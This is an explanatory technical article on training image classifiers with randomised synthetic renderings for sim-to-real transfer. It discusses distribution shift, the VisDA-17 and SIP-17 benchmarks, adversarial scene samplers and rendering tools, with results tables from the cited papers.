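# Domain randomisation and sim-to-real transfer for image classifiers trained on synthetic images

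## Training on synthetic images and testing on photographs

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which need thousands or millions of labelled examples, and collecting the labels is often the expensive part. Synthetic images, which a computer renders from 3D models or generates with a learned model, can avoid this expense, but a network trained on them often does much worse on photographs. One response is domain randomisation, which chooses the lighting, texture, background and camera position of each synthetic image at random from wide ranges, in the hope that the variety will cover real photographs. Researchers call the wider problem of moving a network from simulation to the real world "sim-to-real transfer".

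### From an image to class probabilities

In *Towards Sim-to-Real Industrial Parts Classification with Synthetic Dataset*, Zhu, Bilal and colleagues (2024) present SIP-17, a dataset built around factory picking stations where a camera checks which part a worker has taken. At a truck factory, for example, the camera might have to distinguish between a coupling half, a pinion and two similar gears. Several of the researchers work at the truck maker Scania.

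The network passes the image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and outputs one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, which is called its confidence. The probabilities add up to 100% even when the photograph shows something outside the four classes, such as a coffee cup. The formula also does not guarantee calibration, which means that predictions made at 83% confidence are right 83% of the time.

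Only a network's last layers depend on the list of classes. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) describes replacing the final layer of a 1,000-class network with two new layers, the second with 12 softmax outputs for a 12-class task. Reusing a network this way is common, and it brings real photographs into many projects that describe their training as synthetic.

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) sets out the usual framework, in which training searches for the network weights that give the smallest average loss over the labelled examples. The loss is a number that measures how bad each mistake is. The average is used as an estimate of the expected loss over all future images. The two converge as examples accumulate, and in the simplest case the bound on their difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the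 number of examples. This assumes that the examples and the future images come from the same distribution. A million renderings of gears therefore give an excellent estimate of how the network will do on further renderings, but not necessarily on photographs.

### Why renderings are attractive

Manufacturers usually have CAD (computer-aided design) models of their parts. The rendering program places a known part in each scene, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Zhu and colleagues rendered 1,200 training images and 300 validation images per class in this way for each of two versions of the dataset. They used photographs only for testing, and had 149 of the four parts at the picking station. They also point out that a manufacturer could develop the classifier before there are any parts to photograph.

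### Source, target and the shift between them

The source is the distribution the training images come from, here the images the renderer produces with its settings. The target is the distribution the classifier has to work on, here the images the factory camera records. Source and target can also differ when both consist of real images. Kouw and Loog give the example of a system trained on images from several MRI scanners that performs poorly on images from a hospital's newly installed scanner.

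Here *p* denotes the source distribution, *q* the target distribution, *x* an image and *y* its label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images *q(x)* differs from *p(x)*, but the probability of each label given the image, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. This seems a reasonable first assumption for machine parts, since a clear picture of the first gear should be labelled "first gear" whether a renderer or a camera produced it. The assumption would fail if engineers swapped two part names after exporting the CAD files. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) classes such a change in how labels depend on the input as concept shift.

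Covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct labels do not change, because the network has learned them only from source images. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that predicting well on a new distribution is impossible in general, because the source and target might not share support (the set of images to which a distribution gives any probability). Domain randomisation addresses this problem by widening the range of source renderings until photographs lie inside it, or at least near it.

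The residual shift is the difference between synthetic images and photographs that remains after randomisation. In the SIP-17 dataset, some of this shift comes from surface appearance. Zhu and colleagues randomised the camera, the lights and, in one version of the dataset, the backgrounds, but they gave each part a single colour and used the same metallic sheen, specular reflection and roughness settings for all CAD models. Real gears vary in shine and may have oil or scratches on them. Rendering more images with the same settings would not add any variation in roughness.

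The sim-to-real gap is the drop in accuracy from held-out synthetic images to real photographs. It depends on the network as well as on the two sets of images. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on the same randomised renderings of 15 separate parts and tested them on the same photographs. Their best network, a convolutional design called ConvNeXt, reached 83.2% accuracy, and a vision transformer reached 74.7%.

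### When the mix of classes changes

Parts may also appear in different proportions in the factory than in the training set. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift, where the class frequencies *p(y)* change but the distribution of images within each class, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. In their example, a pneumonia detector is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. More patients have pneumonia, but their X-rays look the same as those of earlier pneumonia patients.

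A classifier should treat ambiguous images differently under the two kinds of shift. Suppose the two gears look identical edge-on, and edge-on views are equally common for both. If the training set holds equal numbers of each gear, the correct probability for an edge-on view is 50% per gear. If the production line carries nine of the first gear for every one of the second, the correct probabilities for the same image become 90% and 10%. This changes *p(y|x)*, which stays fixed under covariate shift. For a clear view of either gear, the correct probabilities stay the same.

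Rendering pipelines are prone to label shift because the obvious choice is to render every class equally often. Lemberger and Panico call the general case prior shift, where training samples are selected by label without knowing the label frequencies in the target. The SIP-17 photographs would not expose this problem because they are nearly as evenly distributed as the renderings, with between 33 and 44 for each of the four parts. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on a production line where some parts are much more common than others.

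Lipton and colleagues offer a correction that needs no target labels. They count the classifier's predictions on target images and use its error rates on held-out source images to estimate the true class frequencies. This assumes the error rates are the same on target images, which is true if the images within each class have not changed. But renderings and photographs of the same gear differ, and a classifier that almost never errs on renderings may err often on photographs. A factory where both class frequencies and image appearance shift therefore cannot trust the correction with error rates measured on renderings.

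### Early work

Researchers used 3D models in computer vision decades before deep networks, but three papers shaped the present approach. In *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014; conference version 2015) downloaded roughly 5 to 25 CAD models per object category, adjusted their poses by hand, and covered them with textures taken from photographs. They then trained a network to classify regions of an image, which is the recognition step inside an object detector. On 20 categories of a standard photographic benchmark, its mean average precision (a detection score out of 100%) was 22% without any real training examples and 28% with five real images per category. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone controller in simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture. In one real building it flew 164 metres with 6 collisions,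 while a simpler controller had 13 over almost the same distance. They argued that wider variation in simulation is more likely to include the properties of the real world. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), popularised the name and stated the testable hypothesis that, with enough variability in simulation, a model will work in the real world with no additional training. Trained with deliberately unrealistic random textures, their network located objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm on average in webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Of the three, only the 2014 work involved classifying objects, since Sadeghi and Levine's network chose flight directions and Tobin's predicted coordinates.

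### Three settings that are easy to confuse

Synthetic-only training means training a network for a task without using real photographs of that task. The network may still have been pretrained on other real photographs, which affects how its results should be interpreted.

In the strictest setting, the network starts from random weights and trains only on synthetic images. Tobin and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that with a large amount of simulated data, random weights did nearly as well as weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet weights helped considerably when simulated data were scarce. Because the task was to locate simple geometric shapes on a table, it seems risky to extend the finding to recognising many varied categories.

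Pre-training on ImageNet and then training on renderings, with no images from the target domain, is far more common. Zhu and colleagues describe their networks as trained only on synthetic data, although all of the networks started from ImageNet weights. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2021) state in *Contrastive Syn-to-Real Generalization* that the pre-trained model is their only source of knowledge about real images. How much pre-training contributes probably depends on the task. Peng and colleagues acknowledged in their work on detectors that ImageNet already included their test categories, but it is unlikely to include two near-identical gears from one truck maker.

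Domain adaptation goes further and trains on real images from the target domain, usually without labels. For the picking station, this would mean collecting unlabelled pictures from the camera for a while and adding them to the renderings used for training. This often takes little effort, but it means the classifier cannot be finished before the parts exist.

Published descriptions do not always make clear whether training used real images. Sadeghi and Levine write that their method uses no real images during training, while Tobin and colleagues describe the same work as starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Real photographs can also be used in the renderings. The textures and backgrounds in the 2014 detector work came from about 900 photographs, and the random backgrounds in SIP-17 come from a photograph collection. No one had to label the target objects for those backgrounds,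 but the training images were not wholly synthetic.

### The VisDA-17 benchmark

Much of the evidence on classification comes from one public dataset, used in the 2017 Visual Domain Adaptation Challenge and described in *VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017). Xingchao Peng, who had led the detector work, also led the team behind the challenge. The classification half of the dataset has 12 classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car, horse, knife, motorcycle, person, plant, skateboard, train and truck.

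The training set holds 152,397 renderings. The organisers rendered each CAD model from 20 camera angles under 4 light directions, and also rendered textured models in plain grey. The paper gives the number of models as 1,907, but the organisers' slides (Peng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017, *VisDA-17 Visual Domain Adaptation Challenge*) give 3,466. Eighty images for each of 1,907 models would make 152,560, close to the actual total, so the paper's figure looks right. The angles and lights follow a fixed scheme rather than being drawn at random from wide ranges, so the standard training set is not domain-randomised in the sense used here.

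VisDA-17 has two sets of real images. The validation set consists of 55,388 objects cropped from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs. The test set consists of 72,372 crops from YouTube video frames, at much lower resolution. The organisers separated them because researchers working without target labels have no legitimate way to tune a method on the target, and had often tuned on the labelled test set instead. With this split, they can tune on COCO and then test whether the same settings work on a second real domain.

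The sim-to-real gap on this benchmark was nearly 72 percentage points for AlexNet, an early deep network that the organisers initialised with ImageNet weights. It scored 99.92% on held-out renderings and 28.12% on the COCO photographs. The score on renderings may be somewhat inflated, since the organisers appear to have split the renderings by image, which would put views of the same CAD model in both the training and held-out sets. Accuracy on the photographs also varied widely by class. It was 64.4% for trains and 52.2% for cars but only 2.9% for people, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing among 12 classes.

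| Training for the task | Network | COCO photographs | YouTube frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings only | AlexNet | 28.12% | 30.81% |
| Renderings only | ResNeXt-152 | 41.21% | 38.62% |
| Renderings only (Chen and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 49.3% | – |
| Renderings and unlabelled target images (DAN, a method that aligns the two sets of features) | AlexNet | 51.62% | 49.78% |
| Renderings and unlabelled target images (challenge winner) | ResNet-152, five networks combined | – | 92.8% |
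| Labelled images from the target | AlexNet | about 87% | 92.08% |
| Labelled images from the target | ResNeXt-152 | – | 93.40% |

Every network in the table started from ImageNet weights, and so did every challenge participant's. The organisers thought this pretraining had made the problem considerably easier. They proposed a version without it, which they called a substantial challenge for the adaptation methods of the time. VisDA-17 results therefore give little information about training without any real images.

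The winning entry nearly matched a network trained on labelled frames from the target domain, but it had unlabelled test images to learn from. A classifier finished before the parts it will recognise have been made would have no such images, so the 28% to 49% in the upper rows is a fairer starting point for it. The two columns are also not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues report accuracy on COCO, which the organisers found to be the harder domain, whereas the challenge ranked entrants on the YouTube frames.

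Scores also depend on how researchers decide when to stop training. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy on photographs varied drastically during training, and that this variation could not be detected without labels for the target images. One of their adapted networks scored 58.37% on the YouTube frames when they chose the stopping point using a rule based on the training loss. They estimated that it could have reached around 80% if they had chosen settings by repeatedly submitting results to the test server and had combined several top models, as some teams did.

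## How randomised renderings are made

A program makes a randomised dataset by randomly choosing the camera, lights, surfaces and surroundings anew for every image, whereas the VisDA-17 renderings follow a fixed scheme of camera angles and lights. Methods differ mainly in how the program chooses these settings. It can draw from hand-set ranges, follow rules about what a scene normally looks like, imitate unlabelled photographs, or search for settings where the classifier currently fails.

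### From a class label to a stored image

The program first chooses a class *y*, such as "first gear", and loads a 3D model of that class. It then samples the scene parameters θ from a probability distribution *p(θ)*. These parameters are a list of numbers and choices that determine everything else in the picture. The renderer turns the class and the parameters into an image, *g(y, θ)*. Finally, the program adds blur, noise and colour changes like those of a real camera, and stores the image with *y* as its label.

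Some parts of θ depend on others, so the program draws them in order. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthRender, an open-source tool that renders industrial parts this way. It picks the surrounding light and the material of the surface the parts will lie on, positions the camera and the lamps, and then chooses the parts. It also chooses distractors, objects that the network should learn to ignore. For each part it tries random poses until the part is mostly in view and does not overlap anything else. After 1,000 failed attempts it leaves the part out. This does little harm when each image contains many parts, as in SynthRender's own object-detection datasets. A classification dataset with one part per image could end up with too few images of the large or awkward parts, so drawing a new scene for the same class would be safer.

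Renderers usually produce cleaner images than cameras do. In *Sensor Transfer*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) imitate a camera in five steps. They shift the red, green and blue channels slightly against each other, as a cheap lens does, then blur the image, change its exposure, add sensor noise and adjust the colour balance. The order, which roughly follows the path of light through a camera, affects the result. For example, blurring the image after adding noise would smooth much of the noise away.

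Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, reports that Mayer and colleagues compared synthetic datasets for optical flow, the task of estimating how each part of an image moves between two video frames. They found that the scenes did not have to be realistic, but that imitating the lens distortion, blur and other flaws of a specific camera improved results on real images. Nikolenko cautions that these findings may not hold for tasks such as recognising objects.

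SynthRender stores the parameter values with each image, so a developer can check whether, for example, most errors on held-out renderings occur in dim light. Some programs instead render images during training and discard each one after use, which, as Nikolenko notes, removes the need to store huge datasets.

### The training objective

Training looks for the network weights *w* that minimise the expected loss

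*R(w)* = E[ ℓ( *f*( *g(y, θ)*; *w* ), *y* ) ], with *y* drawn from *p(y)* and θ from *p(θ)*.

Here *f* is the classifier, ℓ is the loss on one image, and E is the average over all classes and scenes the program could draw. In practice, training minimises the average loss over a finite number of renderings. Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, write ordinary domain randomisation in essentially this form, with *p(θ)* uniform over the allowed settings. *R(w)* is calculated without photographs, so a low value is useful only to the extent that *p(θ)* is broad and relevant.

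Because the program draws θ separately from *y*, nothing in θ helps to predict the label. If every rendering of the first gear were blue and every rendering of the second were grey, a network could reach a very low loss using only colour, but it would fail on photographs if the real gears were both grey. If the program gives both gears random colours, the network has to use their shapes. This is probably the main reason randomisation can help even when none of the renderings looks real.

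The same mechanism does harm when a randomised property determines the class. If two washers differ only in colour, no network can tell them apart once the colours are random. I-AsSET, the dataset of 32 industrial parts that accompanies SynthRender, includes large and small versions of the same steel ball, and scaling these at random would make their labels meaningless. Someone who knows the parts therefore has to decide what θ may change.

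Sampling θ uniformly also spreads the images unevenly. Khirodkar and colleagues point out that it can produce many pictures of the same car under slightly different lighting, most of which the network already classifies correctly.

Khirodkar and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for randomisation, based on a known error bound for learning from several sources. They treat each rendered image as a sample from its own small source domain. If all the images come from one domain at distance *s* from the target, the bound on the target error is *c* + *s*, where *c* depends on the number of images and the lowest error a network of the type being trained could achieve. If the images come in equal numbers from many domains, the average of their distances from the target replaces *s*. They conclude that this lowers the bound because an average varies less than a single distance.

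This conclusion seems too strong. The average distance over many settings varies less than the distance for one randomly chosen setting, but its expected value is the same, and it can never be lower than the distance for the best setting. The argument does support randomisation as insurance when nobody knows which settings are closest to the photographs, which is usually the case.

### One draw with actual values

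The table shows one possible draw for the picking station in SIP-17. The ranges for the camera, textures and distractors come from Tobin and colleagues. The lamp settings follow SynthRender's rules, and the last four rows use ranges that three Sensor Transfer researchers, including Carlson and Skinner, had set by hand in earlier work. The 80 cm starting distance, the 45° field of view and the maximum lamp strength are illustrative.

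| Property | Range | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Part | four parts, equal chances | first gear |
| Camera position | 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a point 80 cm from the part | +3.1, −1.4, +4.0 cm |
| Camera angle | up to 0.1 radians in each direction | +0.04 and −0.07 radians |
| Field of view | within 5% of 45° | 46.4° |
| Total lamp strength | 0 to 100 W/m² | 9 W/m² |
| Lamp colour | white, or one of ten hues at two strengths | pale blue |
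| Texture of the part | plain colour, gradient or checks | red and green checks |
| Texture of the table | plain colour, gradient or checks | gradient from dark blue to yellow |
| Distractors | 0 to 10 | 4 |
| Blur (standard deviation) | 0 to 3 | 1.2 |
| Exposure shift | −0.6 to 1.2 | +0.6 |
| Noise | 0 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Colour shift (red–green, blue–yellow) | −10 to 10 on each axis | +2 and −4 |

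Tilting the camera by 0.07 radians at a distance of about 80 cm moves the centre of the view 5 to 6 cm, so the gear appears off-centre.

By default, SynthRender sets the total lamp strength by a formula rather than at random. Scene *n* of *N* receives *E*max × *u*^γ, where *u* = *n*/(*N* − 1) rises from 0 to 1 over the dataset. With γ = 2, scene 300 of 1,000 has *u* of about 0.3 and receives 9% of the maximum, compared with 30% under a linear increase. Half of the scenes receive less than a quarter of the maximum. Araya-Martinez and colleagues chose this schedule to reduce the number of overexposed images. They call it exponential, although the formula is a power function. The program then divides the total randomly between three lamps, so scene 300's 9 W/m² might be split into 4.5, 2.7 and 1.8 W/m².

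The exposure step treats each pixel value *I* as the output of a sensor receiving light *S*, with *I* = 255 / (1 + e^(−0.85*S*)). It calculates *S* from the pixel value, adds the drawn shift and converts the result back to a pixel value. With a shift of +0.6, a mid-grey pixel rises from 128 to 160, but a bright pixel rises only from 240 to 246 because the sensor is close to saturation.

The rendered image shows a gear with red and green checks under pale blue light, on a table that fades from dark blue to yellow. A factory camera would not record such an image, but the gear has the same outline and teeth as the real part, so "first gear" is still the right label.

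### Ranges set by hand

Tobin and colleagues used the simplest kind of sampler, which draws from ranges that stay the same throughout training. For every image they randomised:

- the number and shape of the distractors on the table
- the position and texture of every object on the table
- the textures of the table, the floor, the robot and the simulated sky
- the position, orientation and field of view of the camera
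- the number of lights, and their position, orientation and specular characteristics (which affect shiny highlights)
- the type and amount of noise in the image

Tobin and colleagues used textures that were plain colours, gradients between two colours, or checks in two colours. These are very crude, but a program can generate any number of them, so the network could train on hundreds of thousands of different textures. Sadeghi and Levine had used about 200 ready-made materials, most of them realistic. Tobin and colleagues rendered their scenes in the physics simulator MuJoCo, whose built-in renderer is not designed to be photorealistic.

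Tobin and colleagues varied appearance far more widely than geometry. They placed the simulated camera by hand to roughly match the real camera's view, then moved it by no more than a few centimetres. They also kept the table at a fixed height, because their network had to work out positions from a single uncalibrated camera. Their method therefore used no photographs but did use some knowledge of where the network would work. A picking station with a fixed camera can use the same approach, but a classifier for pictures from customers' phones would need much wider camera ranges.

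Wider ranges require more images. If θ had only ten properties with five settings each, it would have almost ten million combinations. A network does not need to train on all of them, but Carlson and colleagues regard the number of images needed as the main drawback of domain randomisation, since the samples must be broad enough to include real variation and dense enough for the network to learn it. Nobody can tell from the renderings alone whether a range is too narrow.

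### Rules about scene context

Independent draws produce many scenes that could not occur, such as a car halfway up a wall. Prakash and colleagues (2018) proposed structured domain randomisation, which places objects according to the context of the scene. *p(θ)* becomes a chain of conditional distributions. The program might first choose a type of street, then a layout of lanes and pavements given the street, and then positions for the cars given the lanes. Each step is still random, so the images vary, but cars appear on roads and next to other cars, as they do in photographs.

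Someone has to write these rules or build them into the simulator. In one experiment, Khirodkar and colleagues used a simulator that reproduced the ground plan and camera of two real surveillance scenes. It randomised the positions, textures and lighting of the cars and people, but not the scene around them. Building such a simulator is a lot of work for one camera, and it has to be updated when the camera moves.

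SynthRender can drop factory parts onto a surface and run a physics simulation until they come to rest, for at most 10 simulated seconds. A gear will usually land flat, so edge-on views, in which the two similar gears may look identical, are rarer than they would be with uniformly random orientations. Araya-Martinez and colleagues use the term "guided domain randomisation" for this approach, which keeps lighting, materials and placement physically plausible.

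With 4,000 synthetic images, their best version reached a mean average precision of 95.1% on 508 real images of the 32 parts. This score is for detection, in which the network must find each part as well as name it, so it does not translate directly into classification accuracy. Switching on the physics simulation was one of the changes that helped most. The best version also gave the parts random materials instead of carefully chosen realistic ones, so plausible placement can evidently work well with implausible surfaces.

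Restricting which scenes are sampled can be worse than having no restriction if the rule is wrong. For example, a network trained on gears lying flat will have seen few edge-on views, which become common if a worker holds the gear up to the camera. Independent sampling wastes images on impossible scenes, but it rarely excludes possible ones.

### Camera settings learned from unlabelled photographs

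Unlabelled photographs from the target can help set the ranges. Sensor Transfer leaves the rendered scene unchanged and learns only the parameters of the five camera steps. For each step, a small network turns random numbers into parameter values, such as an exposure shift. The program applies all five steps to a rendering and compares the result with a real image.

The comparison must not depend on what the two images depict, since one may show a truck and the other an empty street. Carlson and colleagues therefore pass both images through the first ten layers of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and compute a Gram matrix for each layer. This matrix records how strongly each pair of visual features occurs together, regardless of their position in the image. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of matrices, and training adjusts the small networks to reduce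 it. The real images need no labels, but using them makes the method a form of domain adaptation.

The experiments used 10,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and two real driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. The learned exposure shift was about +0.08 for KITTI and −0.27 for Cityscapes, which is consistent with the KITTI images being brighter. The hand-set range was −0.6 to 1.2, whereas the learned values hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.025, so the method was closer to calibrating one camera than to randomising over many.

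Carlson and colleagues then trained car detectors and measured their average precision. On KITTI, the score was 51.0% with the original game images, 48.9% when they added images with hand-set camera effects, and 52.7% when they added images with learned effects. On Cityscapes, the scores were 30.1%, 34.9% and 35.5%. Hand-set ranges gave most of the improvement on Cityscapes but lowered the score on KITTI. The researchers suspect that the ranges failed because people had chosen them by looking at daytime images, while half of the new game images showed night scenes. The KITTI scores moved only about two points up or down and have no error bars, so the results are better evidence that plausible-looking ranges can fail than that learning the ranges helps much.

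### Image changes chosen to raise the loss

None of the samplers so far takes any notice of the classifier. An adversarial sampler does, by searching for variations that the classifier currently handles badly. Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic, in *DeceptionNet*, do this with a second neural network that alters finished renderings. If *D* is this deception network, with weights *v*, the objective is

min over *w*, max over *v* of ℓ( *f*( *D(x; v)*; *w* ), *y* ), subject to fixed bounds on what *D* may change.

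Training alternates between two phases. In one phase, the classifier's weights stay fixed while the deception network updates its weights to increase the classifier's loss. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the gradient, which determines the direction in which each weight changes. In the other phase, the deception network stays fixed while the classifier trains to reduce its loss on both the altered and the unaltered images. Zakharov and colleagues found that including the unaltered images consistently improved the results.

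The bounds are essential because without them the deception network could turn every image black. The classifier's best response would then be to assign each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. For four equally common parts, that means 25% each and a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, on every image. This is a stable solution of the min-max problem, but the classifier learns nothing from it.

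The deception network therefore first compresses the image into a short code and then passes the code to several modules, each of which can make only one kind of change:

- The background module replaces the black background of a rendering with a pattern. It starts with simple patterns and produces very complex ones later in training.
- The noise module adds a value between −0.01 and 0.01 to each pixel.
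- The distortion module stretches and bends the image smoothly, with a limit on the strength of the deformation.
- The light module relights the object from a direction of its choice. The lamp's red, green and blue values must lie between 0.8 and 1, and the weight of the ambient light between 0.6 and 1, so the object can never go dark.

After each training step, a projection moves any out-of-range setting back into its allowed range. All the modules must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a setting produces a calculable change in the loss. The light module also needs the direction each part of the surface faces, which a renderer can easily supply but a plain photograph does not contain.

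Zakharov and colleagues tested the method on two classification tasks. In the first, the source was MNIST, which contains black-and-white handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST-M, which contains the same kind of digits blended with patches of colour photographs. MNIST's digits are real handwriting, but the images are clean and uniform, like simple renderings. In the second, the source was a set of renderings of 11 objects from the LineMOD dataset on black backgrounds, and the target was real images of the same objects in cluttered rooms. They also tested each task on a second target without retraining, using digits blended with new photograph patches for the first task and 390 new pictures of three of the objects for the second.

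| Training (accuracy in %) | MNIST-M | Digits on new patches | LineMOD, real images | LineMOD, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 56.6 | 57.2 | 42.9 | 63.1 |
| Source images, random changes from the same modules | 83.1 | 85.8 | 53.1 | 77.2 |
| Source images, DeceptionNet | 90.4 | 89.4 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| PixelDA, using unlabelled images from the original target | 95.9 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
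| Labelled target images | 96.5 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |

PixelDA, a domain adaptation method that learns to make source images look like target images, did better on the target it was trained for but much worse on the new one. Zakharov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A factory that expects to change its cameras or lighting might therefore prefer the method that was trained without images from the old setup.

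The random-changes row is the fairest test of whether the adversarial search itself helps, because the random version used the same modules with the same bounds. The search added 4 to 7 points on the digits and 22 to 43 points on LineMOD. The LineMOD gain is large enough to raise some suspicion about the baseline. Zakharov and colleagues wrote the random version themselves, and its 53.1% score may partly reflect how it drew its settings. The LineMOD classifiers also received depth measurements with the colour image. With colour alone, DeceptionNet's accuracy on the original target was 84.8%, which is more relevant to an ordinary camera.

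DeceptionNet can only alter the pixels of existing renderings. It cannot change the viewpoint or put another part in front of the object, so the original renderings must already include a good range of viewpoints.

### Searching the settings of a renderer

An adversarial method that controls the renderer can change the scene itself. The obstacle is that ordinary rendering software does not report how the loss would change if a lamp moved slightly to the left. Khirodkar and colleagues get around this with reinforcement learning, which learns from trial and error. Their method, VADRA or Adversarial Domain Randomization, replaces the uniform *p(θ)* with a policy π, a probability distribution that training can change:

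min over *w*, max over π of E[ ℓ( *f*( *g(y, θ)*; *w* ), *y* ) ], with *y* and θ drawn from π.

In each round, the program renders a batch of images with settings from the policy and trains the classifier on them. It then renders a second batch, measures the classifier's loss on each image, and uses this as the reward for the settings that produced it. The update, a standard method called REINFORCE, moves the policy's parameters by the average over the batch of

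(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*y*, θ),

where *r* is the reward and *b* is a baseline computed from earlier rewards. Settings with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The renderer can be any program at all, since the method needs only the finished image and its loss.

The paper gives the reward as *r* = −ℓ, the negative of the loss. A policy that maximised this reward would favour the easiest images. The min-max objective and the description of the method both imply the opposite sign, so the minus sign is probably an error in the text.

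A toy experiment shows why hard images can help. The classifier had to name the colour of a simple object, and the policy chose which objects to render from 252 combinations of shape, material, colour and size. Khirodkar and colleagues had found that a network trained only on small objects could reach 100% accuracy on the target images, but one trained only on large objects could not. The policy soon concentrated on small objects, and the classifier did better than with uniform sampling. The target images were also renderings, so the experiment is weak evidence about photographs.

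The test on photographs used a ResNet-18 classifier with ImageNet weights and the Syn2Real benchmark, which has the same 12 classes as VisDA-17 and also uses objects cropped from COCO as its target images. Mean accuracy across the classes was 25.5% with uniform sampling and 27.1% with the policy. Accuracy rose from 3% to 12% on bicycles and from 3% to 10% on trucks, but fell from 48% to 40% on aeroplanes and from 55% to 48% on trains.

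In this test, however, the policy controlled only which class to render, and not the camera, lighting or object pose, which also varied. It rendered more images of classes that the network confused, such as cars and buses, and fewer of easy ones, such as plants and trains. This amounts to changing *p(y)*, and a developer could get a similar effect by giving the confused classes more weight in the loss. The gain of 1.6 points, reported without any measure of variation between runs, is weak evidence that adversarial sampling of scenes helps classification.

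Khirodkar and colleagues also tested a version that uses unlabelled target images. A second classifier learns to distinguish synthetic from target images, and the policy earns extra reward for renderings that this classifier mislabels as target images. The main network is also trained to make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. Average accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 47.6% when only the main network was adapted and sampling stayed uniform. Most of the improvement over 27.1% therefore came from adapting the main network to the target images, and the choice of renderings added about 3 points.

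The car detection results suggest that hard examples are most useful when images are scarce. The policy chose each object's position in the scene, and it more often chose positions where the edge of the picture cut cars off. In the harder of the two surveillance scenes, average precision with 5,000 renderings was 94.7% with the policy and 88.1% with uniform sampling. With 10,000 renderings, uniform sampling scored higher in both scenes, by 98.9% to 98.2% and 97.6% to 96.4%. By then it had produced enough difficult cases by chance, while still producing the ordinary cases that make up most of the real images.

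High loss is a poor guide to which images are worth rendering, because an image of a situation that will never occur in the factory can have the same loss as an image of one that will. Giving a policy unlimited control of the lamps and the camera would lead to the same failure as the black images in DeceptionNet. Adversarial samplers use the allowed range efficiently, but they cannot determine whether it is the right range, so someone still has to set sensible bounds by hand.

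### Rendering tools

Most software now used to make these datasets builds on a general 3D program or a game engine. BlenderProc, whose second version is called BlenderProc2, lets a Python script control Blender, a free 3D program. The script can load models, place them at random without collisions, run physics simulations, and save images with their labels. It renders with Cycles, which follows the paths of light rays through the scene and so reproduces soft shadows and reflections. SynthRender and SynMfg, an earlier tool for manufacturing, both build on BlenderProc.

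Araya-Martinez and colleagues, who developed SynthRender, compare several alternatives by their documented features, without testing them against each other. Kubric also uses Blender, with a separate physics engine, and can spread the rendering of images and videos over many machines. BlendTorch uses Blender's faster renderer and sends images straight to the training program, which can send instructions back. This two-way connection suits an adversarial sampler, whereas BlenderProc and the tools based on it normally produce a finished dataset before training begins. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim is a full robotics simulator with randomisation functions and many types of sensor, but it ties the user to NVIDIA's Omniverse platform. SynthDet runs on the Unity game engine and mainly covers consumer objects, and CARLA, which runs on Unreal, simulates driving.

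The choice of renderer also affects how many images a project can produce. Tobin and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of crude images that were quick to render, while Araya-Martinez and colleagues used 4,000 detailed ones. The last increase in the number of detailed images raised mean average precision by less than half a point. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and Tobin's network sometimes started from random weights. Still, for someone with CAD models of a few dozen parts and one graphics card, a few thousand BlenderProc images with random materials and physically simulated placement look like a sensible first attempt.

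## What each kind of variation contributes

Wider ranges need more images, so researchers use ablations to measure how much each kind of variation contributes. They train the same network on two sets of renderings that differ in one respect, such as whether the lamps move, and compare the results on the same photographs. Ablations are less common with classifiers than with detectors, so this section uses detection results too, mainly as supporting evidence.

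### Backgrounds, coloured light and camera effects

SIP-17, the dataset with the picking station, contains 17 industrial objects in 22 classes, divided into six tasks. Four tasks cover 15 separate parts. In the other two, the classifier must judge whether a worker has assembled something correctly. Zhu and colleagues rendered 33,000 images for a plain version of the dataset and another 33,000 for a randomised version. In both versions they varied the camera angle, the direction and strength of the light, and the rotation, size and position of the part. The randomised version adds coloured light, random background photographs, and random colour tints, blur and noise. Comparing the two versions measures the combined effect of these additions, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

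Zhu and colleagues trained five networks, all starting from ImageNet weights. For one, DINO, they trained only the final layer on the renderings. They report 566 test photographs, but this counts only the separate parts, and their table lists another 254 photographs of assembled parts. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent after training on plain renderings, then after training on randomised ones. The O-ring figures are averages over three classes with 42 photographs each.

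| Network | Cabin parts | Forks | Gears, coupling and pinion | Cross and pins | Wheel with or without screw | O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 64 → 76 | 70 → 87 | 32 → 72 | 51 → 84 | 25 → 40 | 34 → 42 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 50 → 75 | 61 → 88 | 36 → 60 | 59 → 70 | 38 → 50 | 40 → 40 |
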